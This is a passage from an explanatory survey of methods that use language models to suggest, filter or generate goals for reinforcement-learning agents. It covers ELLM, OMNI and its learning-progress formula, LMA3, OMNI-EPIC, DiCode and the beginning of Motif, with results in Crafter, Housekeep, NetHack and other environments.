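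Here, for every object and every place the robot had seen, ELLM prompted text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, with a yes/no question about whether the object should go there. The table compares the model's answers with the survey responses.

| Misplaced objects | Right places accepted | Wrong places rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Peppermint, lamp, lantern, herring fillets, vase | 85.7% | 93.8% |
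| Lamp, sparkling water, plant, candle holder, mustard bottle | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| Pack of Pepsi cans, electric heater, helmet, golf ball, fruit snack | 50% | 94.0% |
| Chocolate, ramekin, pan, shredder, knife | 66.7% | 87.6% |

The model was good at rejecting wrong places, such as a vase in the kitchen sink, but less reliable at recognising right ones. Each object has only a few right places, so a single mistaken "no" lowers the score a lot. It also removes the robot's reward for putting the object there.

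Some of these errors were differences of opinion. The model put the vase on the living room table, which was wrong according to the survey, and rejected the living room cabinet as a place for the pan, which was right according to the survey. Many people would give the model's answer in both cases. Du and colleagues suspect that the people surveyed disagreed among themselves. If so, no model could match their answers perfectly.

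ELLM put more objects in the right place during pretraining than RND, APT and a novelty-seeking agent in three of the four rooms. The novelty-seeking agent earned a reward for each new way of picking up or placing an object, so it also focused on moving objects, but its reward didn't depend on where they belonged. ELLM's lead was largest in the first two rooms, where the language model's answers matched the survey most closely. This fits the idea that the quality of the suggestions matters, although four rooms are too few to be sure.

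Housekeep favours ELLM because its score measures agreement with what people consider tidy, and Du and colleagues chose it expecting that exploring sensible goals would help. The results show that a language model can supply this kind of common sense, but not that it would help where the best arrangement is one people wouldn't think of.

### Using the skills on a new task

The usual way to apply what an agent learned in pretraining is fine-tuning, in which the same network continues training with the reward for the new task. In Crafter, this worked badly for every method, including the oracle. Early in fine-tuning, the agents often unlearned all their useful behaviour, even how to move around to reach objects.

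Du and colleagues' explanation depends on the agent's algorithm, DQN, in which a network predicts how much reward will follow from each action and the agent usually picks the action with the highest prediction. During pretraining, small rewards arrive often, so the network learns to predict a lot of reward for walking up to a tree. On the new task, there may be no reward until the agent has made a sword. The agent walks up to the tree as usual and gets nothing, so the network lowers its prediction for that action. Soon the network predicts no more reward for the agent's old habits than for standing still.

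Du and colleagues tried to prevent this by slowing learning, freezing part of the network, bringing the two kinds of reward to the same scale, and starting with fewer random actions. These changes helped somewhat but also made the agent learn more slowly or end up worse than one trained from scratch.

Guided exploration worked better. A new agent starts from scratch on the new task and, like any DQN agent, sometimes acts at random to explore. Du and colleagues replaced half of those random actions with actions chosen by the pretrained agent. The pretrained agent no longer learns, so it can't lose its skills, and the new agent has no false expectations to correct. The new agent ends up next to trees and tables more often than it would if all its exploration were random.

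They tested this on seven tasks, including attacking a cow, mining stone, and chopping four trees in a row. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven. The version that could see its goals did best on average, but the researchers gave it a list of steps for each task, which RND and APT couldn't have used. Results also varied a lot between runs. For instance, most ELLM agents had learned to place a table during pretraining, but few had learned to make a wood sword, so success at the sword task depended on how soon the new agent happened to make one.

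In Housekeep, fine-tuning did work for ELLM. Both rewards were for tidying, as judged by the language model in pretraining and by people in the task, so the agent's expectations of reward stayed roughly accurate. The version that received its goals as input still got worse when fine-tuning began, because it read the whole list as a single piece of text and changing one goal made the entire list unfamiliar.

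So the more the suggested goals differ from the final task, the stronger the case for using the pretrained agent only as a guide.

### The cost of asking at every step

A query to the language model took about 0.02 seconds, so a training run of five million steps would have spent 27 hours on queries and cost thousands of dollars. Du and colleagues avoided most of this by storing the answers and reusing them when a caption repeated. Captions in Crafter repeat often because they list the kinds of object in view but not their number or position. By the end of the project, new runs needed almost no queries. A more detailed caption would give the model more information, but it would repeat less often. Smaller language models would have been cheaper, but the agents did worse with them.

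### What later work built on ELLM

Codex and text-davinci-002 are long out of date, so their error rates are not a good basis for estimating those of current models. Later researchers have also changed almost every other part of ELLM.

One early change was to give the language model information about the agent's performance. ELLM's prompt describes only the current scene, so it leaves out whether the agent has failed at the same goal for a thousand episodes. *AdaRefiner* (2023) uses feedback from the agent to refine the suggestions. It scored 28.2% in Crafter after five million steps.

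DLLM instead rewards the agent inside a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. The agent practises on these predictions, which include a caption for each imagined action, so it can earn a reward for reaching a suggested goal in its imagination. This lets it connect a suggestion with steps that come well before the goal. After one million steps in Crafter, DLLM with GPT-4 scored 26.4%. Dynalang, another agent with a world model, scored 16.4% when given the same suggestions but no reward for following them.

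When Liu and colleagues had the language model suggest goals without knowing anything about the agent's situation, DLLM did much worse but still beat Dynalang, so part of the benefit came from the model's general knowledge of what is worth doing in such a game. Doubling the reward for following suggestions severely hurt performance, because the agent pursued them at the expense of the game's own reward.

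Liu and colleagues also compared two language models. GPT-4 broke common sense in 10.8% of its suggestions, compared with 8.3% for the older GPT-3.5, and 38.8% of its suggestions didn't fit the situation, compared with 20.6%. Yet the agents trained with GPT-4 did slightly better, scoring 38.1% after five million steps, against 37.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 suggesting, more than twice as often, something the agent could do but hadn't yet done in that episode. The difference is too small to show that GPT-4 is the better choice, but the comparison does show that a model can make more mistakes without making the agent worse, perhaps because an agent loses little by failing at an impossible goal.

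ELLM did badly in Liu and colleagues' harder tests. In Minecraft, where the aim was to obtain a diamond, it collected an average reward of 0.3, compared with 10.0 for DLLM and 4.1 for PPO, a standard learning algorithm that used no language model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the task was too complex for ELLM. Its learner evidently couldn't carry out the language model's suggestions, even when they were good.

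A stronger language model doesn't necessarily change this. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran ELLM in Craftax-Classic with DeepSeek-V3, a much newer model, in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*. They queried it for goals only every 200 steps to save time and money. In their own method, SGRL, a language model writes a program that picks goals from a description of the scene. The agent runs this program, and the language model only has to update the goals' priorities every two million steps.

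Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, went further by training a small image-and-text model to suggest goals specifically for this game. The table combines results from the two papers after five million steps. PPO learned from the game's own reward, so these scores aren't comparable with ELLM's original results, which came from agents that had no game reward during pretraining.

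| Method | Where the goals come from | Score | Training speed (steps per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No suggested goals | 24.8% | 13,530 |
| ELLM | DeepSeek-V3, asked every 200 steps | 28.4% | 90 |
| AdaRefiner | DeepSeek-V3, with feedback from the agent | 28.5% | 30 |
| SGRL | A program written by DeepSeek-R1 | 33.8% | 1,850 |
| Small model without training for the game | The model itself | 26.7% | Not reported |
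| Small model trained for the game | The model itself | 34.9% | Not reported |

ELLM scored 3.6 points more than PPO, but PPO's results varied by 5.7 points between runs, so the advantage is uncertain. ELLM is clearly slower. At these rates, five million steps take PPO about six minutes and ELLM more than 15 hours. A designer with a fast simulator might do better to use those hours for more PPO training. ELLM is easier to justify where each step takes more time or money, as it does with a real robot. AdaRefiner's feedback brought almost no improvement over ELLM in this test.

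SGRL also restricts the agent to actions that fit its current goals. When Qi and colleagues enforced this strictly, the agent did well at first but later fell behind one that could sometimes ignore the restriction, scoring 38.5% against 43.9% after ten million steps. So letting the agent depart from the language model's advice can help, even when that advice speeds up early learning.

Training improved the small model from 26.7% to 34.9%, which suggests that knowing the game matters more than general common sense. Qi and colleagues trained it on two million pairs of goal lists. The better list in each pair was the one a planning program had used at that moment, and the worse one was a modified version, for example with the goals reordered or taken from a slightly earlier or later step. Language models had written the planning programs, and no person labelled the examples. The training therefore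 taught the model what works in Craftax-Classic rather than what people find interesting.

The comparison at five million steps doesn't count the 90 million steps of play it took to collect this data. For a third of those steps, the agent started with an iron pickaxe so that the data would include more diamonds. Even so, the trained model beat SGRL by only about one point, and its agents still rarely unlocked the hardest achievements.

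Other researchers avoid constant queries by consulting the model in advance. In *SENSEI* (2025), a model compares images from the environment, and a reward function learned from its choices then guides the agent. The language model in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* is also used only before training, and it helped most when the agent was working towards a single target task.

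However, a language model's advice can hold the agent back if it never changes. Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PriorZero* on text adventure games, with a language model that rates possible actions instead of suggesting goals. When they left the model unchanged, it helped early on, but the agent's progress then stalled at a mediocre level. The agent did poorly even in the easier of the two games used for this comparison. Adjusting the model to the agent's experience removed the limit, but only if the agent had already learned something about the game. When they adjusted the model from the start, its advice got worse, and the agent's performance collapsed in the harder game. They ran each unsuccessful version only once, so the details may not hold up. ELLM never adjusts its language model, so it may run into the same limit in a long training run.

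## Having the model sort tasks into interesting and boring: OMNI

ELLM gives its language model only the current scene, so the model keeps suggesting "chop tree" long after the agent has learned to do it. OMNI, short for Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness, tracks how well the agent does every task on a list. It gives a language model the tasks the agent can already do. The model marks others as boring, and the agent then practises those much less often. Zhang and colleagues call a language model in this role a model of interestingness.

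OMNI gives the agent one task at a time and rewards it for completing that task, even if the language model labelled it boring. The language model's judgement only changes how often each task comes up. A bad judgement can waste practice, but it can't make OMNI reward the agent for nonsense, as ELLM sometimes did when its agent "mined" grass.

### One round of the algorithm

OMNI repeats the following steps throughout training:

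1. It tests the agent on every task and records the success rates.
2. It corrects each rate for what a random policy would achieve.
3. It calculates the agent's learning progress on each task.
4. It turns learning progress into a sampling weight, so that tasks where the agent is changing fastest get the most practice.
5. It asks the language model which tasks are boring, given what the agent can do.
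6. It multiplies the weights of the boring tasks by 0.001.
7. It rescales the weights into probabilities and draws tasks from them until the next round.

Because the factor in step 6 is small but not zero, OMNI makes boring tasks rare without ruling them out.

The correction in step 2 matters for tasks that a random policy sometimes completes by luck. If $p$ is the agent's success rate and $p_{\text{rand}}$ is the random policy's, the corrected rate is

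$$\hat p=\frac{p-p_{\text{rand}}}{1-p_{\text{rand}}}.$$

If a random policy collects wood in 25% of attempts and the agent does so in 40%, the corrected rate is $0.15/0.75=0.20$. A corrected rate of zero means the agent does no better than chance, and a rate of one still means it always succeeds.

### Measuring learning progress

OMNI takes its measure of learning progress from Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*. They trained an agent in Minecraft to collect any of 107 items on request. If only one item in a hundred is learnable at a given moment, an agent that practises all of them equally needs about a hundred times as much data to get the same amount of useful practice as an agent that practises only the learnable one.

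A common alternative is to practise tasks with middling success rates, which seem neither too easy nor too hard. Kanitscheider and colleagues explain that this can keep an agent practising a task it has already mastered. For example, an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If it starts there 20% of the time, its success rate can never exceed 20%, however skilled it becomes. Learning progress avoids this problem because it falls to zero when the agent stops improving.

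Measuring a change is harder than measuring a level. Over a short interval, the difference between two success rates is mostly noise, and over a long one it misses recent changes. Kanitscheider and colleagues therefore keep two running averages for each task. The fast average follows the measured success rate, and the slow average follows the fast one:

$$p_{\text{fast}}\leftarrow \alpha \hat p+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{fast}},\qquad p_{\text{slow}}\leftarrow \alpha\, p_{\text{fast}}+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{slow}},$$

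where $\alpha$ is a small number such as 0.1. While the agent improves, the fast average runs ahead of the slow one. Once it stops improving, the slow average catches up and the gap closes.

Learning progress is the size of this gap after a function $f$ has stretched the low success rates and squeezed the high ones:

$$LP=\big|f(p_{\text{fast}})-f(p_{\text{slow}})\big|,\qquad f(p)=\frac{(1-c)\,p}{p+c\,(1-2p)},\qquad c=0.1.$$

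The function maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. It rises steeply at first, with a slope of 9 at $p=0$, and is almost flat by the end, with a slope of 1/9 at $p=1$. The table shows some examples.

| Slow average | Fast average | $f$ of slow | $f$ of fast | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.692 | 0.192 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.900 | 0.931 | 0.031 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.988 | 0.015 |
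| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.692 | 0.500 | 0.192 |

A rise in success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 counts about thirteen times as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. Kanitscheider and colleagues want this because they aim for the agent to learn as many tasks as possible rather than perfect a few. They would much rather see it go from 0.01% to 5% on a new task than from 95% to 99.99% on an old one, and the formula gives the first change a value of about 0.32 and the second about 0.006. An agent also needs more attempts at a task where it rarely succeeds, because it learns from its successes. Finally, running averages lag behind the agent's current performance, so favouring low success rates helps direct practice to a task as the agent starts to learn it.

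The steep start also makes the formula sensitive to luck. In *Syllabus*, Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OMNI as part of a software library and tested each Crafter task in four episodes per round, with $\alpha=0.1$. If an agent that has always failed a task succeeds in one of the four episodes, the fast average rises to 0.025 and the slow one to 0.0025, which gives a learning progress of about 0.17. A single success can lead to more practice than a solid improvement on a familiar task. This is mostly useful for an agent looking for new skills, because the gap between the two averages will close again if the success was a fluke.

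### Why forgetting counts as progress

The last row of the table shows a task that the agent is getting worse at. Its learning progress is still high because the formula ignores the sign of the change. In Kanitscheider and colleagues' experiment, an agent that practised only where it was improving went through cycles of forgetting. As it got better at collecting saplings, it spent more time on the surface, improved at other surface tasks and so practised those more too. Meanwhile, it almost completely forgot how to collect items underground, and it recovered only when the method detected new progress on those items. When the method counted losses as well as gains, the agent resumed practising a declining skill before losing it completely.

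This version learned to collect 82 of the 107 items (with a success rate above 5% counting as learned), while an agent that practiced all items equally learned 17. Most of the improvement came from an additional reward for obtaining any item, whether or not the agent had been asked for it. With equal practice, that reward raised the number to 43, and restricting it to items the agent couldn't yet collect reliably raised it to about 70. Choosing items by learning progress added the last dozen. Each method was run only once, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

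### From progress to practice

An agent that always practised the task with the highest learning progress might forget everything else. Kanitscheider and colleagues instead compare each task's progress with the average and pass the result through an S-shaped curve, which gives a high weight to tasks far above average and a low weight to most others. Because the curve levels off at the top, one exceptional task can't take up all the practice. In their experiment, about a fifth of the tasks received roughly 90% of the weight.

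Learning progress still doesn't distinguish "collect seven wood" from a more useful task, so OMNI uses the language model to make that distinction.

### How the language model sorts the list

OMNI prompts the language model to identify which tasks are boring given that the agent does well on a particular other task, and goes through the tasks from highest success rate to lowest. Rating each task separately wouldn't work well, because a task like "collect two wood" is dull only for an agent that can already collect wood. The table shows an example with eight tasks, using invented success rates and model answers.

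| Round | Most successful unsorted task | Success rate | Tasks the model marks as boring | Tasks left to sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect wood | 95% | Collect two wood, collect seven wood | Place table, place two tables, make wood pickaxe, collect stone, collect four stone |
| 2 | Place table | 60% | Place two tables | Make wood pickaxe, collect stone, collect four stone |
| 3 | Make wood pickaxe | 20% | None | Collect stone, collect four stone |
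| 4 | Collect stone | 5% | Collect four stone | None |

OMNI first takes the task the agent does best, "collect wood", and puts it in the interesting group. It then asks the language model which of the remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can collect wood, and puts those in the boring group. It repeats these steps with the unsorted task the agent does best, until every task is sorted.

"Collect wood" ends up among the interesting tasks even though the agent has almost mastered it. This does no harm, because the agent's learning progress on it is close to zero, so it will get little practice anyway. A task gets much practice only if the agent's performance on it is changing and the language model hasn't marked it as boring.

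The order can affect which tasks OMNI keeps. If the agent happened to score slightly better on "collect two wood" in the latest tests, OMNI would keep that task and probably mark "collect wood" as the boring variation. Which one the agent practises makes little difference when the tasks are this similar, but the order could matter more if the first task were a narrow version of a broad one.

Because the task list is fixed, the same questions recur and their answers can be stored. The code that Zhang and colleagues published for Crafter includes saved answers from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, so anyone can repeat the training without paying for queries. ELLM also stores answers, but it needs a new one for every new description of a scene. OMNI's main computational burden is testing the agent on every task in every round, which becomes heavy when the list is long.

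### What the agent learned in Crafter

Zhang and colleagues gave the agent a list of 1,129 tasks in Crafter. They considered 15 interesting, such as collecting coal, placing a furnace and making an iron pickaxe. Another 90 were boring because they only involved doing one of the 15 several times, up to ten for collecting and up to five for making or placing things. The other 1,024 were impossible and represented the many tasks in a large world that are far beyond the agent.

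The agent saw its current task and had up to 300 steps to complete it. It received a reward of 1 for success and −1 for running out of time. It then got another task in the same world, and this continued until the episode ended after 1,500 steps. The researchers compared uniform sampling, in which every task is equally likely, with learning progress and OMNI.

Uniform sampling wastes most of the agent's practice on a list like this, because about 91% of the tasks it picks are impossible and only 1.3% are interesting. When Sullivan and colleagues rebuilt the experiment, the agent trained with uniform sampling did barely better than one acting at random. Sampling by learning progress avoids the impossible tasks, because the agent's success rate on them never changes. According to Sullivan and colleagues, the original experiment showed that both learning progress and OMNI are effective in Crafter.

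OMNI differs from the learning-progress method only in giving boring tasks lower weights, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the human-interest prior. Of the 105 tasks that can ever show progress, 90 are repeats, and without the prior they take practice away from the next real step towards iron and diamonds.

The prior can help more when the list contains more distractions. With ten repeats instead of 90, an agent guided by learning progress would waste less practice, and the language model would have less to remove. The researchers also decided which tasks were interesting, and they chose the kinds of distractions they expected a language model to recognise.

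### What happens to the boring tasks

An agent may still learn a task that the language model has marked as boring. In Crafter, the boring tasks need the same skills as the interesting ones. A single network plays all the tasks, so it can use what it learns about finding and chopping trees when the task is "collect six wood". Repeated versions of a task also share its prerequisites. The agent needs a stone pickaxe to collect any iron, so learning to make one brings all the iron tasks within reach.

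Excluding a task from practice may therefore help the agent learn it, if the time goes to a skill the task depends on. But each of the 90 boring tasks in this experiment repeated an interesting one, which is the best case for this kind of transfer. If the language model marked a skill as boring and nothing else on the list resembled it, practice on the other tasks would not teach it. To find out how much a filter harms learning, a designer has to test the agent on the tasks the filter removed as well as those it kept.

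### A hand-made oracle

Zhang and colleagues also built an oracle, a version of OMNI in which a hand-made rule replaces the language model and identifies boring tasks without error. Comparing the two versions shows how much the language model's mistakes reduce the agent's performance.

When the only distractions are repeats, one line of code that ignores every task with a number above one could separate interesting tasks from boring ones just as the language model does. A language model is more useful when nobody can write such a rule. Zhang and colleagues did add less obvious distractions in other experiments, including tasks that combine several others and tasks that reword another using synonyms.

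### Two other environments

Zhang and colleagues also tested OMNI outside Crafter. One test used BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows short instructions in simple English. The other used a kitchen in AI2-THOR, a 3D simulator of household rooms. In the kitchen, the language model wrote the tasks itself instead of sorting a list that somebody else had made.

This spares the designer from having to think of every task, but changes what the prior excludes. In Crafter, a task that the model labels boring stays on the list with a low weight. The agent in the kitchen never gets a task that the model doesn't propose, so OMNI rules out goals there in the same way as ELLM does.

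This version also comes closer to the situation Zhang and colleagues warn about when they invoke Goodhart's law. The language model writes the tasks, but nobody trains it to write higher-rated ones, so there is still little pressure to exploit flaws in its judgement. A task generator trained on the model's ratings might learn to produce descriptions that sound novel and worthwhile but teach the agent nothing. A designer can watch for this by having people rate a sample of the generated tasks. If the model's ratings keep rising and the people's ratings don't, the generator is probably exploiting the model.

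### Does the result hold up?

Sullivan and colleagues repeated the Crafter experiment using their own implementation within the original training code. In runs of 10 million steps, their versions of learning progress and OMNI matched the original success rates throughout training. Each run took about 14 hours on a single consumer graphics card, so a small research group could repeat the experiment.

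The OMNI paper also compared learning progress with a simpler rule that favours tasks with a high value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. This value is highest at 50% and falls to zero for tasks the agent always or never completes. The rule has the flaw that the jungle planks illustrate, because a task stuck at a 20% success rate would keep its value of 0.16 forever. In Crafter, though, the rule did significantly better than learning progress.

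Sullivan and colleagues added OMNI's language model to the better rule and report that the combination didn't work well. So the language model's judgement doesn't help with every way of choosing tasks. A designer should compare OMNI with the simple rule alone before paying for a language model.

Choosing tasks by the agent's progress was also less useful in other games. In NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, it sped up training at first but led to a worse final result than random choice. In Neural MMO, a simulation with 128 agents, it brought no noticeable benefit. Sullivan and colleagues suspect that Crafter suits such methods because mastering one task gives the agent exactly what it needs to learn the next. In NetHack and Neural MMO, the method had to choose between numbered levels or maps rather than goals, which made the test harder. OMNI was left out because it needs meaningful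 task descriptions, and a language model can't tell from a number whether a level or map is interesting.

### When a boring task is a stepping stone

OMNI asks whether a task is interesting given what the agent has already learned. It doesn't ask what the task would help the agent learn later. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* criticises OMNI for this and proposes a different question. Before training, a language model estimates which tasks would make which others easier. In simplified form, the score of a task $m$ is then

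$$S(m)=h\big(LP(m)\big)\,\big[w(m)+\alpha D(m)\big],$$

where $h$ turns learning progress into a priority, $w(m)$ is how much the designer cares about the task itself, $D(m)$ is the estimated benefit to other tasks the agent hasn't yet solved, and $\alpha$ here sets the balance between the two. In OMNI, the bracket would simply be 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one.

In one experiment, agents had to gather 64 pieces of wood in Craftax. Agents that practised only this task never succeeded. Neither did agents guided by learning progress alone, because without any success on the target they had no progress to follow. Agents given the language model's estimates practised gathering smaller amounts first and moved on to 64 as they became reliable at those. After about 1.5 billion steps, they succeeded in 17% of attempts on average, though results varied a lot among the five runs.

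OMNI's language model treats tasks like collecting these smaller amounts as boring. The experiment didn't include OMNI, but using it would probably have deprived these agents of most of the practice they needed. This problem was less likely to arise in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the counts stopped at ten. Collecting 64 takes much longer, and an agent that has practised only single pieces may never get that far by chance.

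When the designer cared about all 256 tasks equally, the model's estimates of interest helped an ordinary agent learn somewhat faster, but it ended up doing about as well as one that used learning progress alone. The estimates had a lasting benefit for an agent that could reuse earlier skills as ready-made routines, raising its average success rate from 25.5% to 31.3%. So a designer who wants a broad range of skills can probably treat repeats as boring, but one with a particular target should first check whether reaching it depends on tasks that look boring.

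### Near misses

OMNI also can't distinguish an agent that fails completely from one that almost succeeds, because it relies on success rates and both agents score zero. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, give an example from the strategy game StarCraft. A team of agents reduced the other side to a single unit, then lost. Its win rate was 0%, so a method based only on wins would provide no reason to continue with the task.

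The method prompts a model that can interpret video with a recording of the game, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and has it pick the most interesting task to practise next. In this case, the model recommended staying with the same battle, and the team's win rate rose to about 80%. Across the StarCraft experiments, the method produced better training sequences than the same model without video or methods based on numerical scores. The model was small, with seven billion parameters, and its recommendations took up about 1% of the training time.

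Pantè and colleagues compare a model that watches video of the agent to a sports coach, who would rather watch a match than read a summary of it. Video helps the model judge what the agent is close to learning, which OMNI measures by learning progress instead. The model still relies on its human-like preferences to choose what is interesting, however much of the agent's behaviour it sees.

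## Having the model invent worlds, compare events or choose where to return

With ELLM and OMNI, the designer usually still has to build the environment and supply a test for whether the agent has reached each goal. Other methods give some of this work to the language model, or use its preferences differently, such as to reward events or choose where to explore from. These methods also apply the human-interest prior at a different stage. For example, a model that judges what the agent has already done may reward something it would never have proposed.

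### Naming goals after they happen: LMA3

LMA3 is an agent that starts without a list of goals. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) tests it in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven ingredients, four tools and seven pieces of furniture. An episode lasts 25 steps, and at each step the agent picks one of the 30 to 50 commands available.

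ChatGPT has three jobs in this system:

- After each episode, it reads the record of what happened and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, whether or not the agent was trying to. This is called relabelling.
- It judges whether the agent really achieved those goals and the ones it was attempting. These judgements serve as the reward.
- After the first 4,000 episodes, it also proposes new goals and splits each one into two to four steps that the agent has already mastered.

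Suppose the agent puts an apple in the dishwasher while acting at random. If ChatGPT lists this as a goal, the agent stores the commands that led to it and can repeat them later or combine them with others. Nobody has to think of the goal beforehand. Storing commands works here because the kitchen is the same at the start of every episode. In a changing world, the agent would need to learn a policy instead.

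Because ChatGPT reads the whole episode rather than one action at a time, LMA3 can also reward goals that ELLM can't, such as bringing an onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher.

LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes, but some describe the same skill, such as "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple". Its success on 69 goals that the researchers wrote and never showed it, such as slicing a potato, is a better measure of what it learned. By the end of training, the agents had stored commands that achieved 98% of these goals, compared with 100% for an agent trained on them.

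Colas and colleagues got the 98% figure by searching the agents' memory with an exact test for each goal. ChatGPT's labels had missed some successes because it described other things that happened in those episodes. An agent that relies on these descriptions can't deliberately repeat something ChatGPT left out. ChatGPT also made mistakes as a judge, accepting 9% of the failures and rejecting 9% of the successes in a sample of 100 episodes that people checked.

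The examples in the prompt affected what ChatGPT picked out. When the researchers replaced 11 simple examples with more elaborate ones, such as roasting two vegetables and frying a third, the agents collected a wider variety of goals, and more of those goals combined several actions.

ChatGPT recognised more varied goals in the agents' behaviour than it proposed. It recognised goals such as wasting food and packing potatoes and apples in the dishwasher, but nearly all the complex goals it proposed involved preparing a dish. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the small kitchen. But the unusual goals came from the same kitchen, so ChatGPT's idea of what people do in kitchens probably played a part too.

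### Writing the environment as well: OMNI-EPIC

LMA3 can't go beyond what its kitchen allows. In Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, a language model writes the program for a new environment each time it invents a task. The name combines OMNI with "Environments Programmed in Code". One round works as follows:

1. **Archive.** The system keeps the description and code of every task it has tried, and records whether the agent learned it. The archive starts with three tasks that the researchers described.
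2. **Task generator.** The system picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the ones most similar to it, including failures. A language model reads them and proposes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
3. **Environment code.** A language model writes a Python program for a physics simulator. The program sets up the objects, moves them, calculates the reward and decides when an episode ends. If the program doesn't run, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.
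4. **Second interest check.** The task generator saw only part of the archive, so its proposal may be too close to an earlier task. A language model compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the whole archive, and the system discards it if the model finds it uninteresting.
5. **Training.** A simulated robot with six actions, such as moving forward and jumping, practises the task. It starts with the policy from the most similar task that it has already learned.
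6. **Success check.** A separate piece of code tests whether the robot completed the task. If it didn't, the language model can change the environment or the reward for another attempt. After a limited number of attempts, the task enters the archive as a failure.

The success check is separate from the reward. If the task is to run forward, the reward might depend on the robot's speed at every moment, which helps it learn, while the success check only tests whether the robot got past a certain point. The robot never trains on the success check, so it has less opportunity to exploit mistakes in it.

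The check can still be wrong. In a study, 50 participants agreed with it 72.7% of the time. Errors matter more here than in a single experiment, because later tasks build on those the archive lists as learned.

Training takes a long time, so Faldor and colleagues first ran the system for 200 rounds without training the robot, assuming it would succeed at every task. The language model started from three tasks, none of which had moving objects, and went on to propose kicking balls at moving targets, delivering objects, crossing moving platforms and fetching things from connected rooms. This run shows how varied the proposals were, but not whether a robot could learn them.

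Five shorter runs included training. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second interest check rejected 1. The language model used both the successes and the failures to propose new tasks. After the robot crossed one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model proposed a bridge with both, which the robot also learned to cross. When the robot couldn't push a box to a target on a moving platform, the model left pushing out of later platform tasks.

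The second check rejected only one of these 23 proposals, so almost all the selection happened when the language model generated them. A designer can review the rejected tasks for mistakes but has no record of the tasks the model never proposed.

### What the interest judgements added

To test whether the interest judgements made a difference, the researchers removed the request for interesting tasks from the prompts and skipped the second check. They ran this version and the full system three times each, again without training. They then mapped all the tasks by the meaning of their descriptions and code, divided the map into squares, and counted the squares each version filled. The full system filled significantly more than the version without interest judgements, and it also filled more than a version without an archive. In runs with training, the full system also did better on a measure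 of progress, though this measure only counts tasks that a language model rates as interesting.

The cause of the difference in variety is unclear. The interest check counts a task as interesting if it is, for example, new, surprising, different or worthwhile, so removing the judgements also removes much of the pressure to differ from earlier tasks. The experiment shows that asking for interesting tasks produces more varied ones, but it doesn't show that human ideas of what is worthwhile contributed. Also testing a version that asks only for tasks unlike the earlier ones would be useful.

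### Building worlds for one target game

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) introduces DiCode, a newer system that also writes environments in code but doesn't select them by interest. DiCode is meant to make an agent better at the full version of Craftax, which has underground floors with stronger enemies.

DiCode starts from an earlier world that the agent solves at least half the time, while still failing at any existing variations of it. A language model then reads the world's description and the agent's success rates, and writes a new variation. One early world gave the agent extra materials and ready-made workstations so that it could practise making iron armour. Once the agent did this well, the model wrote a new version without the extra materials or workstations.

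At first, agents tended to ignore the goals of these worlds because it was easier to collect resources and eat food, which the ordinary game rewards. Mitsides and colleagues solved this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's average total reward per episode of the ordinary game.

The table shows the average return, meaning the total reward per episode, in the ordinary game after two billion steps of training.

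| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Picks starting worlds at random | 46.44 |
| Language model sets goals but can't change the worlds | 42.82 |
| Ordinary game only, no invented worlds | 41.59 |
| Language model sees neither the earlier world nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

Setting goals without changing the worlds brought little benefit. Most of the improvement came from making difficult goals temporarily easier to reach, and the improvement disappeared when the model had no information about the agent. With the full system, the agent defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, while agents trained with the other methods never defeated one. If a designer has a particular game in mind, a language model may be more useful for designing exercises than for judging which goals are interesting.

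The language model's ideas about good exercises still come from human writing, so DiCode has a human prior of its own. Mitsides and colleagues say that reliably telling useful practice worlds from distracting ones remains an open problem.

### Comparing events: Motif

Judging something is often easier than producing it, so Klissarov and colleagues designed Motif so that the language model only has to choose between two events. Motif also finishes querying the model before the agent starts training, whereas LMA3 queries it after every episode and cost about $240 per run at 2023 prices.

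The researchers tested Motif in NetHack, a game that displays a short message on 10–20% of its screens. These messages describe events, such as a door opening or the player killing a monster, so no separate captioner is needed. The researchers recorded games played by agents learning to maximise the game's score, and drew 500,000 pairs of observations from the recordings. For each pair, Llama 2, an open-weight language model from 2023, explained what the messages meant and chose the better of the two, or neither.

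A neural network $r$ then learns to give each message a score that fits these choices. According to the network, the probability that the language model prefers message $a$ to message $b$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}.$$

Suppose "The door opens" has a score of 2 and "It's solid stone" has a score of 0. The formula gives a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1)\approx 0.88$ that the model will choose the door. Training moves the scores further apart if the model chooses the door every time, and closer together when it chooses neither message.

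Motif doesn't use these scores directly as rewards. The intrinsic reward for a message $m$ is

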